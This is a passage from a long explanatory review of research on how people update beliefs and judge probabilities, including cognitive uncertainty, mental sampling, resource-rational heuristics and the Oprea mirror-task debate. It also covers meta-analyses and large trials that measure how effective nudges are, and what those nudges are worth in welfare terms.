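The best-supported findings are that people usually infer too little from evidence, neglect base rates, and judge a sample by its proportions more than its size. There is much weaker evidence that people overreact when a sample has exactly the same proportions as one of its possible sources (for example, four red chips out of six when one bag is two-thirds red), as representativeness would suggest. Grether found signs of this overreaction in 1980 and much less clear ones in 1992. In the pooled data, the estimated effect is close to zero but too imprecise to rule one out.

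Benjamin also found conflicting evidence on the popular claim that people update more on good news than on bad. Psychologists had nearly always found this when they told people how common misfortunes such as car theft or Parkinson's disease are. Economists ran more controlled experiments, in which people received random signals about, for example, their own score on an intelligence test. Three of these studies found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news in at least some conditions, and five found no difference. None of the explanations Benjamin considered accounts for the conflict.

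Confirmation bias has better support. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) estimated that people misread 19% of the signals that contradicted what they already thought, and behaved as if they had missed 28% of all signals. Confirmation bias strengthens the influence of existing beliefs, while base-rate neglect weakens it. Benjamin suspected that confirmation bias is stronger when the starting odds are near even, and base-rate neglect when they are extreme, but he knew of no experiment that had tested this.

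Errors about base rates may have no single cause. In an experiment published in 2023, 23 volunteers estimated probabilities such as the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram or of drunkenness after a breathalyser test. The base rate, the rate of false alarms and the test result each influenced their answers, but together accounted for only about 30% to 45% of the variation. No factor accounted for significantly more than an equal share. The proportions are rough because the sample was so small, but they fit the pooled estimates, in which people misuse both the evidence and the base rate.

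### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Kahneman had objected to Edwards that people jump to conclusions every day. The pooled experiments seem to contradict him, but nearly all those with a single draw had used fairly strong evidence. When the two bags were mirror images, the mostly red one always held at least 60% red chips. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (Michael Thaler, not the Richard Thaler of *Nudge*) tested much weaker evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021). They told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and showed them one card from a deck picked at random. The majority suit made up from just over 50% to about 95% of a deck.

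Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but by too much when the evidence was weak and too little when it was strong. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people behaved on average as though it were 0.88 × S^0.76. For a person who follows this curve exactly, the answers would be:

| Share of the majority suit in each deck | Correct probability | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|
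| 51% | 51% | 51.9% |
| 55% | 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 75.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% |

The overreaction is small in percentage points, but a person who moves from 50% to 51.9% has treated the card as almost twice as informative as it is. Such errors could matter for people who check the news or the stock market several times a day, since each item they see contains very little information.

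Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way to update their beliefs but not how far. Someone with only a rough idea of how strong the evidence is will assume it is closer to ordinary strength, and so will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The explanation also predicts a weaker pattern among people who have a better idea of the strength, and people with more experience of the task did show a weaker pattern.

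In an experiment without cards, the researchers asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning before and after it scored. A basket that gives a team the lead changes that chance little in the first quarter and a lot in the fourth. The fans overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct probability. They used the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as the Bayesian's uncertainty falls. Someone who gives a team a 50% chance of winning has an uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which falls to zero when the match ends. The squared changes in a Bayesian's probability during the match should therefore add up to 0.25 on average. If a bettor goes from 50% to 70% and back, the squared changes already total 0.08, but the bettor's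 uncertainty is still 0.25.

The researchers applied this test to about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of American share options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was still far away and news was weak. Close to the end, they moved too little or about the right amount, given what traders were learning. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the card experiment. But the pattern appears in such different settings that it is unlikely to come only from the oddness of laboratory tasks.

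Forecasts do not always fit the rule about weak and strong evidence. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that people mostly underreact in experiments with decks and urns but overreact in surveys about the economy. Their later paper, *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (2026), explains this difference by people's limited attention to several features of the evidence at once. Suppose a company's sales jump, and only a tenth of such a jump usually lasts. A forecaster who ignores this and assumes that half of every jump lasts will overreact to small and large jumps alike. The rule therefore holds when people overlook one feature but can fail when they overlook several.

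### Cognitive uncertainty

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) proposed that much of this behaviour, including the probability weighting of prospect theory, comes from cognitive uncertainty, meaning people's doubts about their own answers. This uncertainty differs from risk, because a person can know every probability in a gamble and still be unsure what it is worth to her.

The account works in three steps. Someone facing a hard problem first reaches a rough idea of the best answer, which is right on average but varies from one attempt to the next. Because she knows it is rough, she mixes it with a default, the answer she would give if she had no idea. Harder problems make the first idea rougher, so she leans more on the default:

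average answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the problem gets harder. For a yes-or-no question the default is often 50%. In VoxEU's *Cognitive uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber give the example of Barack Obama, whose officers told him in 2011 that there was a 30% to 95% chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound. Obama replied that it was 50:50, which Enke and Graeber read as meaning that he didn't know.

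The formula can imitate prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman's median student in 1992 valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. With λ = 0.71 and a default of $36, the formula gives the same two values for a person who cares only about average winnings. Two adjustable numbers can match almost any two prices, so this fit is not evidence that the formula is right. Enke and Graeber added a separate measure of the doubt.

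In online experiments with more than 3,000 people, participants valued a gamble and then said how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a dollar of their answer. After probability problems, participants said how certain they were of being within two percentage points of the correct answer. People expressed some doubt about more than 80% of the gambles and more than 90% of the probability problems. The more doubt they expressed, the closer their answers were to the middle. When people expressed no doubt, the median valuation showed essentially no probability weighting.

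Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder without changing the odds, for example by writing a probability as an algebraic expression. People became less sure, and their answers moved further towards the middle. This is a problem for prospect theory as Tversky and Kahneman wrote it, because their weighting function depends only on the probability and not on how hard it is to read. Any updating formula that gives people a fixed *c* and *d* has the same problem.

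Shading towards 50% can't explain the usual answer to the cab problem, which is above 50% when the right answer is below it. It also predicts that people who start from even odds will react too little to all evidence, but Augenblick and colleagues found that people react too much to weak evidence. They attribute the difference to what people are unsure about. People who don't know which way the evidence points stay near their starting belief, while people who know the direction but not the strength assume a moderate strength.

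### Judging from a few mental samples

Enke and Graeber's formal model treats the rough first idea as the result of a limited number of mental draws, and other researchers have built theories on this assumption. For example, a person judging the chance of rain might recall a few days that looked like today and count how many had rain. Recalling more days brings her answer closer to the truth on average, but takes more time.

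A few mental samples can be enough for many choices. Suppose one of two options is the better one with probability 0.7, and a person's samples favour it 70% of the time. If she follows a single sample, she picks the better option in 58% of cases. If she follows the majority of three samples, she does so in 61%, and with five in 63%. Unlimited samples would give her only 70%. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that, when samples take time, the best policy is often to take very few, sometimes only one.

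Small samples are a poor basis for stating a probability, however. A person who recalls four dry days would be rash to say that rain is impossible. In 2020 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that people correct for this as a Bayesian would, by starting from a neutral belief and updating it with the samples. In a simple version, the person adds one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day to the four dry days, and so estimates the chance of rain as 1/6.

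This correction can produce the Linda error. Suppose the chance that a woman like Linda is a bank teller is 5%, and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%. Someone who takes ten samples for the first question gives an average answer of 1.5/12, or 12.5%. Combinations are harder to imagine, so she may take only four samples for the second question, which gives an average of 1.16/6, or 19%. She ranks the combination higher because she took fewer samples for it, without relying on resemblance.

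Sampling theories also predict that errors in related probability judgments can cancel out. By the laws of probability, the chance of A plus the chance of B equals the chance of both plus the chance of at least one. Suppose the true figures are 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%, and a person moves each one a fifth of the way towards 50%. She will say 34%, 26%, 18% and 42%. Every answer is wrong, but both sides add up to 60%. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts tested this in 2014 with questions about the weather, using a related model in which people make random errors when they count remembered cases. On average, the two sides were almost equal. This would be hard to explain if people judged each event by a separate rule of thumb that ignored probability. The errors cancel only if people shift all four answers by the same fraction, so the cancellation weakens when they take fewer samples for combinations,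 as in the explanation of the Linda error.

### Heuristics as the best use of limited computation

Theories of sampling describe what people do when they think briefly. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths used resource-rational analysis, which they set out in a 2020 paper, to address how long people should think. A researcher first describes the problem a person has to solve and its perfect solution. The researcher then lists the methods the mind could plausibly use, with the time and effort each takes, and works out which best balances accuracy against that time and effort. Finally, the researcher compares that method with what people do and revises the assumptions if they differ.

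Anchoring is their best-known application. Suppose a person's first guess is 40 units from the truth, and every step of further thought halves the remaining error. She loses one point for each unit of error, and each step of thought costs either three points or one:

| Steps of thought | Remaining error | Total loss if a step costs 3 | Total loss if a step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
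| 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 16.25 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 6.6 |

If she loses three points for each step, she should stop after three steps, with an error of 5 that still leans towards her first guess. An observer would call this a bias, although more thought would have left her worse off. If she loses only one point for each step, she should take five steps, and her bias nearly disappears.

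In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested whether people weigh accuracy against time when they adjust an estimate from an anchor. They changed how much time and errors cost people in an estimation task. People adjusted further when errors cost more and less when time cost more. Tversky and Kahneman's original explanation, that people adjust too little, doesn't predict when they will adjust more.

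The three accounts overlap, since each of them can produce answers that are too close to the middle or to a starting point. They differ in what else should happen:

| Account | Source of the error | What it predicts beyond the error itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive uncertainty | people lean on a default when they are unsure | a person's stated doubt shows how far the answer will be from the correct one, in gambles and probability problems alike |
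| Mental sampling | people judge from a few remembered or imagined cases | the same person's answers vary at random, so averaging several of them improves accuracy |
| Resource-rational analysis | further thought costs more than it gains | errors shrink when accuracy pays more or thinking becomes cheaper |

Some evidence supports the predictions about stated doubt and repeated answers. Enke and Graeber report that people who express more doubt also give more variable answers when they face the same problem again. Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that the average of two guesses by the same person was more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart.

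The prediction about rewards has held up less well outside estimation tasks. Enke, Uri Gneezy and several colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to well-known problems, including ones on base rates and anchoring. The students spent about 40% longer on them than students with no money at stake, but did hardly any better. A supporter of resource-rational analysis can reply that extra effort doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with evidence. This is plausible, and it fits the large gains from teaching natural frequencies, but it attributes the errors to a lack of knowledge instead of a sensible saving of effort.

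Replies like this lead critics to object that any behaviour is optimal under some cost. If somebody in the anchoring example stops after one step, a researcher can say that each step must cost her 15 points, which makes stopping there optimal. Savage had met the same difficulty with his stunt pilot. The analysis is testable only if the costs are determined independently of the behaviour it explains. Researchers can measure them in one task and apply them in another, or change them and see whether behaviour changes by the predicted amount. In the anchoring experiments, changing the costs changed behaviour in the predicted direction. This supports the analysis, but less strongly than showing that people stop at the best point would.

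A similar problem arises when researchers explain biased updating by distrust. Only the likelihood ratio of the evidence matters to a Bayesian, so a witness who says "blue" for 80% of blue cabs and 20% of green ones gives the same evidence when he says it as one who says it for only 8% and 2%. Noor and Yang (2026) prove in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* that a person whose updating breaks this condition but meets the other Bayesian ones can be described as a Bayesian who doubts that the information works as she has been told. Edwards's cautious students may have been like this, but to show that distrust caused their caution, an experimenter has to measure or vary distrust, as Enke and Graeber did with doubt.

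Resource-rational analysis brings the two older schools closer together. It defines a perfect answer by Bayes' rule and expected utility, as Tversky and Kahneman did, and treats heuristics as sensible ways of falling short of it, as Simon did. It still differs from Gigerenzer's view, because it implies that a person with unlimited time should use more of the information. Gigerenzer and Brighton thought she might do better to keep ignoring it, although the work on extreme priors showed that a Bayesian with a suitable prior would not benefit from ignoring information.

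### Oprea's riskless lotteries

If people lean towards the middle because a problem is hard, they should do so even when it involves no risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with imaginary boxes of money. In one task, 10 of 100 boxes contained $25 and the rest were empty, and participants said how much they valued opening one at random, which is a gamble with a 10% chance of $25. In another task, which Oprea called a mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain, but they had to work that out.

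People valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles. They paid too much for the equivalent of a small chance and too little for the equivalent of a large one, and they appeared loss averse when no loss was possible. People who made larger errors with the mirrors also valued the gambles further from their average value. Oprea concluded that much of what prospect theory describes is people making mistakes in valuing complicated things, and has little to do with attitudes to risk.

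Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed Oprea's data in 2025. Wu (2025) blamed "measurement error produced by a confusing experimental design" in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the post announcing their paper. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that 75% of the participants made at least one mistake on simple questions about the instructions. Among the other 25%, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

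Simonsohn adds that confusion alone can produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a prospect worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50. Choices between two options avoid this bias, because a person choosing at random between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25 takes each half the time. In Wu's experiment with such choices, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

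Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the same error-free participants, the average valuation of mirrors still differs from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and errors in valuing mirrors are still correlated with behaviour in gambles. He also says that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that mistakes became much rarer as participants worked through them. He had never claimed that people treat gambles and mirrors identically, only that the same kind of mistake affects both.

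The critics have the stronger case about how much of prospect theory's pattern difficulty explains. A minority's large errors can distort an average, and most people who clearly understood the mirrors valued them correctly while still showing the pattern in the gambles. The link between a person's errors in the two tasks is also ambiguous, since someone who guesses carelessly will do so in both. But Oprea's experiment does show that the pattern can appear without any risk, and earlier researchers could easily have mistaken such a pattern for an attitude to risk. Enke and Graeber's results also suggest that difficulty contributes to the pattern in ordinary gambles.

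Prospect theory describes people's choices equally well whether those choices come from taste or confusion, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to help them. A woman who pays $14 for a 5% chance of $100 because she enjoys long shots has made no mistake, but if she pays that much because she couldn't work out what the chance was worth, it would help to tell her that such tickets return $5 on average.

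Researchers have no agreed way of telling these cases apart. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods in experiments on risky choice: looking for a specific misunderstanding, asking people how confident they are, and checking, as Oprea did, whether the same pattern appears in a related "mirror" task where it is clearly wrong. The methods picked out different choices as mistakes and implied different things about people's real attitudes to risk. In *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, Enke and his co-authors replied that they treat low confidence as a sign of error only when independent evidence agrees with it. Their example was impatience about money, where people's doubts, their inconsistent answers, their behaviour in riskless mirror tasks and the effect of harder problems all led to the same conclusion. For choices between gambles,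 officials who relied on people's confidence would still try to correct different choices from officials who relied on mirror tasks.

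## 2022–2026: What large trials and pooled studies show about nudges

An official who wants to help people needs to know how much a nudge will change what they do, whether they choose badly because of bias, noise or lack of time. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. After they corrected their data in 2022, the average effect across 447 estimates was d = 0.43.

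The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. If employees save $200 a month on average with a standard deviation of $100, a nudge with d = 0.43 raises the average by $43. For a yes-or-no choice, a nudge with the same d raises the share who say yes from 50% to about 69%, or from 10% to about 20%. Mertens and colleagues compared this effect with those of education campaigns and financial incentives.

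### Correcting for publication bias

Mertens and colleagues had noticed that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which is a common sign of publication bias. Suppose a nudge does nothing, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. Their estimates of the effect size d will vary around zero with a standard error of about 0.2, and only estimates above about 0.39 will count as statistically significant successes. If journals print only those, the published effects will average about 0.47. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error is 0.02, and the published effects will average only about 0.05.

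Statisticians correct for this in two main ways. Selection models compare how many published results fall just above and just below the threshold for significance, where chance would produce no sudden jump. If results above the threshold seem four times as likely to reach print, each result below it counts four times. With 60 significant results averaging 0.50 and 20 others averaging 0.10, the plain average is 0.40 and the corrected one is

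(60 × 0.50 + 80 × 0.10) / 140 ≈ 0.27.

The other method fits a line to the estimates plotted against their standard errors and extends it to a standard error of zero, which gives the effect expected in a study of unlimited size. If studies with a standard error of 0.2 average 0.50 and those with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.27, the estimated effect at zero is 0.04.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined models of both kinds and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better. The last column of this table is a likelihood ratio, which here compares an average effect of zero with an average effect of some other size:

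| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | Average d after correction | How many times as probable the data are if the average is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 34 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

A ratio near 1 means that the data favour neither side, so "no evidence" in the title is true for nudges as a whole but does not mean that they have no effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, and the data were about three times as probable if the average effect was not zero as if it was zero. The evidence against an average effect was strong only for information nudges.

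Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They emphasised how much the effects differ. Assuming severe publication bias, the average was 0.08, but 95% of the effects were spread up to 1.00 above or below it. They thought defaults were one of the few nudges for which there was reason to expect large and consistent effects. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that in four of six policy areas the published effects stop abruptly around zero, as if the failures had been left out. A few very large effects also pull the average up, so 63% of effects are smaller than the average.

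These corrections rest on assumptions that may be wrong. The line through the standard errors treats every difference between small and large studies as a distortion, but some differences may be real, because a researcher can speak to each of 50 participants, while a trial with 500,000 usually sends a letter. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes a different weakness in selection models, which usually assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that researchers found many harmful effects and left them unpublished. The published data can't show whether that happened or whether most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and almost none backfire.

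The blog post adds that, even in the corrected models, the positive true effects average 0.26 or 0.44. These averages are of limited use to an official, because any set of effects spread around zero includes positive ones, and the official can't know beforehand whether a new nudge will be among them. The post's estimate that about 72% of the significant positive results would recur in an exact repetition is more useful, because it suggests that many individual nudges work even if the average effect is close to zero.

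Statistical corrections cannot repair bad data, and the original sample included eleven papers by Brian Wansink, a food researcher whose university found he had committed academic misconduct. Collins points out in *How big is the effect of a nudge?* that the sample also included an honesty experiment that its journal retracted.

### Averages of unlike things

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, objected to the average itself, corrected or not. They looked up the largest and smallest effects among the reminders and the food nudges. The largest food effect, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria sold pasta in portions 50% bigger than usual and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told them that "there was no nudge". According to Replication Index, d was so large because everyone who finished the dish had eaten the same amount,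 which made the standard deviation that d divides by small. For the calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.80.

The lowest food effect, −0.24, came from an imaginary menu that listed the vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The researchers had correctly predicted that this would put people off, but the pooled study counted it as a nudge that backfired. The largest reminder effect came from a trial that sent bedtime text messages to 46 teenagers. The messages did not lengthen sleep overall, but they did among the 20 white students, and the pooled study included only that result.

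The average of the two food effects is 1.42, which is no help in predicting the effect of a nudge on any menu or in any cafeteria. Simmons and colleagues also doubted the corrected averages. Maier and colleagues found that financial nudges have no effect on average and that their effects do not vary, which would mean that the default in a car insurance policy has no effect on drivers. That is very hard to believe given the results from New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

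The objection is right about forecasts, because someone planning a reminder should look at trials of similar reminders and ignore an average that includes studies about pasta. But Mertens and colleagues also claimed that nudges work across a wide range of behaviours, populations and places. Their evidence was the published average, so the claim is weaker if most of that average comes from selective reporting, as it may.

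### All the trials of two nudge units

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies in *RCTs to Scale* (2022). They obtained every trial that two large American nudge units had run, whether or not anyone had published it. One unit belonged to the federal government, and the other was the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos compared them with nudge trials from academic journals:

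| | Average gain in take-up | Gain relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33% |
| All trials by the two units | 1.4 percentage points | 8% |

Take-up here means the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as applying for a benefit. The gain in take-up reported in journals is about six times as large as the gain in the nudge units' trials in percentage points, and about four times as large in relative terms. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 percentage points, to selective publication, made worse by the journal studies' small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, because the units mostly changed letters and emails, while academic researchers could try stronger methods.

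The figure for the journals depends heavily on one study about bananas. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) calculated in *Meaningless Means #2* that removing it lowers the figure from 8.7 to 6.4 points. According to Data Colada, DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the 37 largest of the 74 effects and found one more doubtful study.

The units' figure is the best available evidence on whether a typical government nudge works, because failed trials could not be left out of it. The control groups' take-up was about 17%, so a gain of 1.4 points corresponds to a d of about 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Maier and colleagues estimated from the published studies. An effect that size can still be worthwhile, since sending a better letter to a million people brings 14,000 more responses. Improving a letter the agency already sends costs almost nothing, but if it has to send a new one at 50 cents each,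 every extra response costs about $36.

### Later pooled studies

*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article on self-regulation, reports the results of *Assessing Nudge Impact* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was d = 0.27. It was 0.29 when the researchers averaged over models of publication bias, but 0.004 when they corrected for the larger effects in small studies. Nudges that change the structure of a choice had an average effect of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for those that give information, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Hu and colleagues noted that such corrections can go too far, and that only three of the 14 meta-analyses were preregistered.

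*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 6,327 randomised trials of financial incentives and boosts as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction, but the evidence that it was above zero remained very strong. The true effects varied around the corrected average with a standard deviation of 0.13. If they follow a bell curve, about three in ten are zero or negative.

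Social comparison has done poorly in recent health research. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of messages that tell people how others behave, such as how much they drink. The messages' small average benefit disappeared after correction for publication bias.

In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of households and individuals. The studies tested information, appeals, social comparison and other methods without financial incentives. The average effect was d = 0.09 before correction and zero after it. The data were 64 times as probable if the average effect was zero as if it was not.

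But nearly all of this result came from the method that draws a line through the standard errors. With selection models alone, the average was 0.06 and the data favoured neither side. The eleven estimates for changes in choice architecture also held up better than most. Their average was 0.35 before correction and 0.17 after it, but there were too few of them to rule out zero. Hardaker and colleagues add that most studies are too small to detect the effects that remain plausible. The largest studies had an uncorrected average of 0.028, and a trial needs about 40,000 people to detect an effect of that size reliably.

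A saving can be useful even when d is near zero, because d measures an effect relative to how much people differ from one another. If household electricity use has a standard deviation equal to half its average, letters that cut use by 2%, as the American energy reports did, have an effect of d = 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Whether that saving is worth the postage depends on the price of electricity and the harm done by generating it, which d does not measure.

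### What lasts

Most trials measure behaviour over weeks or months. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that the effect of home energy reports shrinks by 10% to 20% a year once households stop receiving them. Automatic pension contributions continue without reminders, so economists expected their effect to last.

In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and three colleagues estimated the long-run effect of automatic saving policies in nine American pension plans. They took into account that workers often change jobs, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and that many withdraw their savings when they leave. They estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Increasing the contribution automatically every year adds only another 0.3%, partly because many employees opt out of the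 increases.

A hypothetical example shows how the jump in participation that Madrian and Shea found, from 49% to 86%, could shrink this much. Suppose each extra member saves 3% of pay and the employer adds another 1.5%. Averaged over all employees, saving rises by 0.37 × 4.5%, or about 1.7% of pay. If a third of the extra members would have joined within a few years anyway, the lasting gain is 1.1%. If the others withdraw half of their money when they change jobs, the gain falls to slightly under 0.6%, or about $220 a year for someone who earns $40,000.

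Withdrawn savings can still help someone through a month without work, though Americans who withdraw early usually pay a tax penalty. Borrowing can also offset some of the gain from automatic enrolment. In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (2024), John Beshears and colleagues studied small British employers, which had to start enrolling their workers on different dates. Each extra month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average worker's pension savings and £7 to debts such as personal loans and overdrafts, so the added debt equalled about a fifth of the added savings.

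Automatic enrolment raises saving much less in the long run than early studies suggested, but it still compares well with the subsidies that governments have traditionally used. Raj Chetty and colleagues estimated in 2014 that each dollar the Danish government spent on tax subsidies for pension saving raised total saving by about one cent. Most people did not respond to the subsidies, and those who did mainly moved money from other accounts. Automatic contributions raised total saving substantially.

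### Nudges as price changes

Economists would like to make the same comparison in other markets. List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, collected 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and of prices. They then asked how large a tax or subsidy would have to be to change behaviour as much as the average nudge. The answer uses the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%:

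equivalent price change = effect of the nudge / price elasticity

The average electricity nudge cuts use by 4.75%, and the elasticity is 0.45, so the nudge does as much as a tax of about 11%. The other markets give larger figures:

| Market | Average effect of nudges | Price elasticity | Equivalent price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less use | 0.45 | 11% tax |
| Water | 6.5% less use | 0.38 | 17% tax |
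| Cigarettes | about 14% less demand | 0.49 | 28% tax |
| Alcohol | 19% less drinking | 0.57 | 34% tax |
| Flu vaccination | 35% more vaccinations | 0.33 | 104% subsidy |

The equivalent tax on a typical American packet of cigarettes is about $2.25. Reminders and preset appointments do about as much for flu vaccination as making the vaccine free.

These figures depend heavily on the price elasticity used. Mertens and colleagues cite Allcott's estimate that the 2% saving from home energy reports is equivalent to a short-term price rise of 11% to 20%. List's elasticity of 0.45 implies a rise of only about 4%. Households react less to a price in the first months than over the years in which they replace a heater or a fridge. The flu figure rests on only nine estimates of how people respond to the vaccine's price.

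The other weakness is publication bias, which List and colleagues found signs of in the electricity, cigarette and flu studies. When they corrected for it by giving nonsignificant results more weight, most of their estimates hardly changed. But this is a selection method, and in the climate studies only the other method removed the average effect. Readers who trust the nudge units' trials more than the journals have reason to treat these price equivalents as upper estimates.

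### Cost-effectiveness and total welfare

In 2017 Benartzi, Thaler, Sunstein and colleagues argued that governments should invest more in nudges because they change behaviour more per dollar than traditional policies. List and colleagues confirm this in all five markets. Per dollar, electricity nudges achieve about three times as much as taxes, flu nudges about four times as much as subsidies, and cigarette nudges about fifty times as much as taxes. The comparison with taxes is a little unfair because it counts the tax consumers pay as a cost, although the government still has that money to spend.

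A cheap policy can have a small effect, so cost-effectiveness does not show which policy does the most good. List and colleagues therefore estimated how much each policy benefits society as a whole. They assumed that a nudge corrects a mistake made by the person who receives it. On this assumption, if information about running costs makes a household use 4.75% less electricity, the household had been behaving as though electricity were 11% cheaper than it is. At a price of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, the mistake is worth about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

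Generating the electricity also harms other people, mainly by warming the climate, and the researchers put this harm at 19 cents per kilowatt-hour. The best tax covers both the mistake and the harm, so it is about 20 cents. The nudge removes the mistake of 1.4 cents and leaves the household with no reason to consider the 19 cents. This is why the best electricity tax yields about seven times as much benefit as the nudge:

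| Market | Yearly benefit per person of the best tax or subsidy | Yearly benefit per person of the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (per household) | $744 | $104 |
| Alcohol (per drinker) | $278 | $196 |
| Flu vaccination | $61 | $28 |
| Water (per household) | $26 | $23 |
| Cigarettes (per smoker) | $69 | $104 |

Cigarettes are different because smokers mostly harm themselves. List and colleagues put the harm to others at $0.68 a packet and the average smoker's mistake at more than three times that. Because the mistake varies a lot between smokers, a uniform tax is too high for some and too low for others, while a nudge that corrects mistakes changes each smoker's behaviour by the right amount. But the United States already taxes cigarettes at $3.01 a packet, almost exactly the best rate of $3.00. The researchers estimate that adding a nudge to that tax would make society worse off by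 about $6 per smoker a year, because smoking would fall below the best level.

The electricity tax's rank above the nudge is more certain than its sevenfold advantage. A tax of 20 cents would raise the price by about 150%. If each 1% still cut use by 0.45%, households would give up about two-thirds of their electricity, and no study has observed a change that large. The nudge's $104 is also too high, because the formula for total benefit leaves out the cost of delivering the nudge, which averaged $54 per household. Adding the nudge to the best tax raises the total only from $744 to $746.

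### Labels that change behaviour but may lower welfare

The most important assumption in these calculations is that nudges correct mistakes, and few experiments can test it. Hunt Allcott, Daniel Cohen, William Morrison and Dmitry Taubinsky tested it in *When Do Nudges Increase Welfare?* (2025), using fuel-economy labels on cars and health warnings on sugary drinks. They compared people's choices with an estimate of what they would choose without mistakes. On average, the labels and warnings moved people towards more efficient cars and fewer sugary drinks, but may still have lowered welfare.

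This can happen because a label may influence the wrong people. Suppose Ana drinks three more cans of cola a week than she would if she fully understood the health risks, and Ben drinks the right amount. The loss from a mistake grows roughly with its square, because the first can too many is almost worth having and each further can is less so. Their total loss is 3² + 0², or 9. If a label makes Ben cut out two cans and Ana ignores it, the loss rises to 3² + 2², or 13. If Ana cuts out two cans and Ben ignores the label, the loss falls to 1. Average drinking falls by one can a week in both cases, so the two labels would look equally successful in a trial that measured only the average.

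Allcott and his co-authors found no sign that the labels had more influence on people who made bigger mistakes, and the labels seemed to make the size of the mistakes vary more from person to person. They show that if a tax already corrects the average mistake, the labels affect welfare only through this variation, not through their average effect on purchases.

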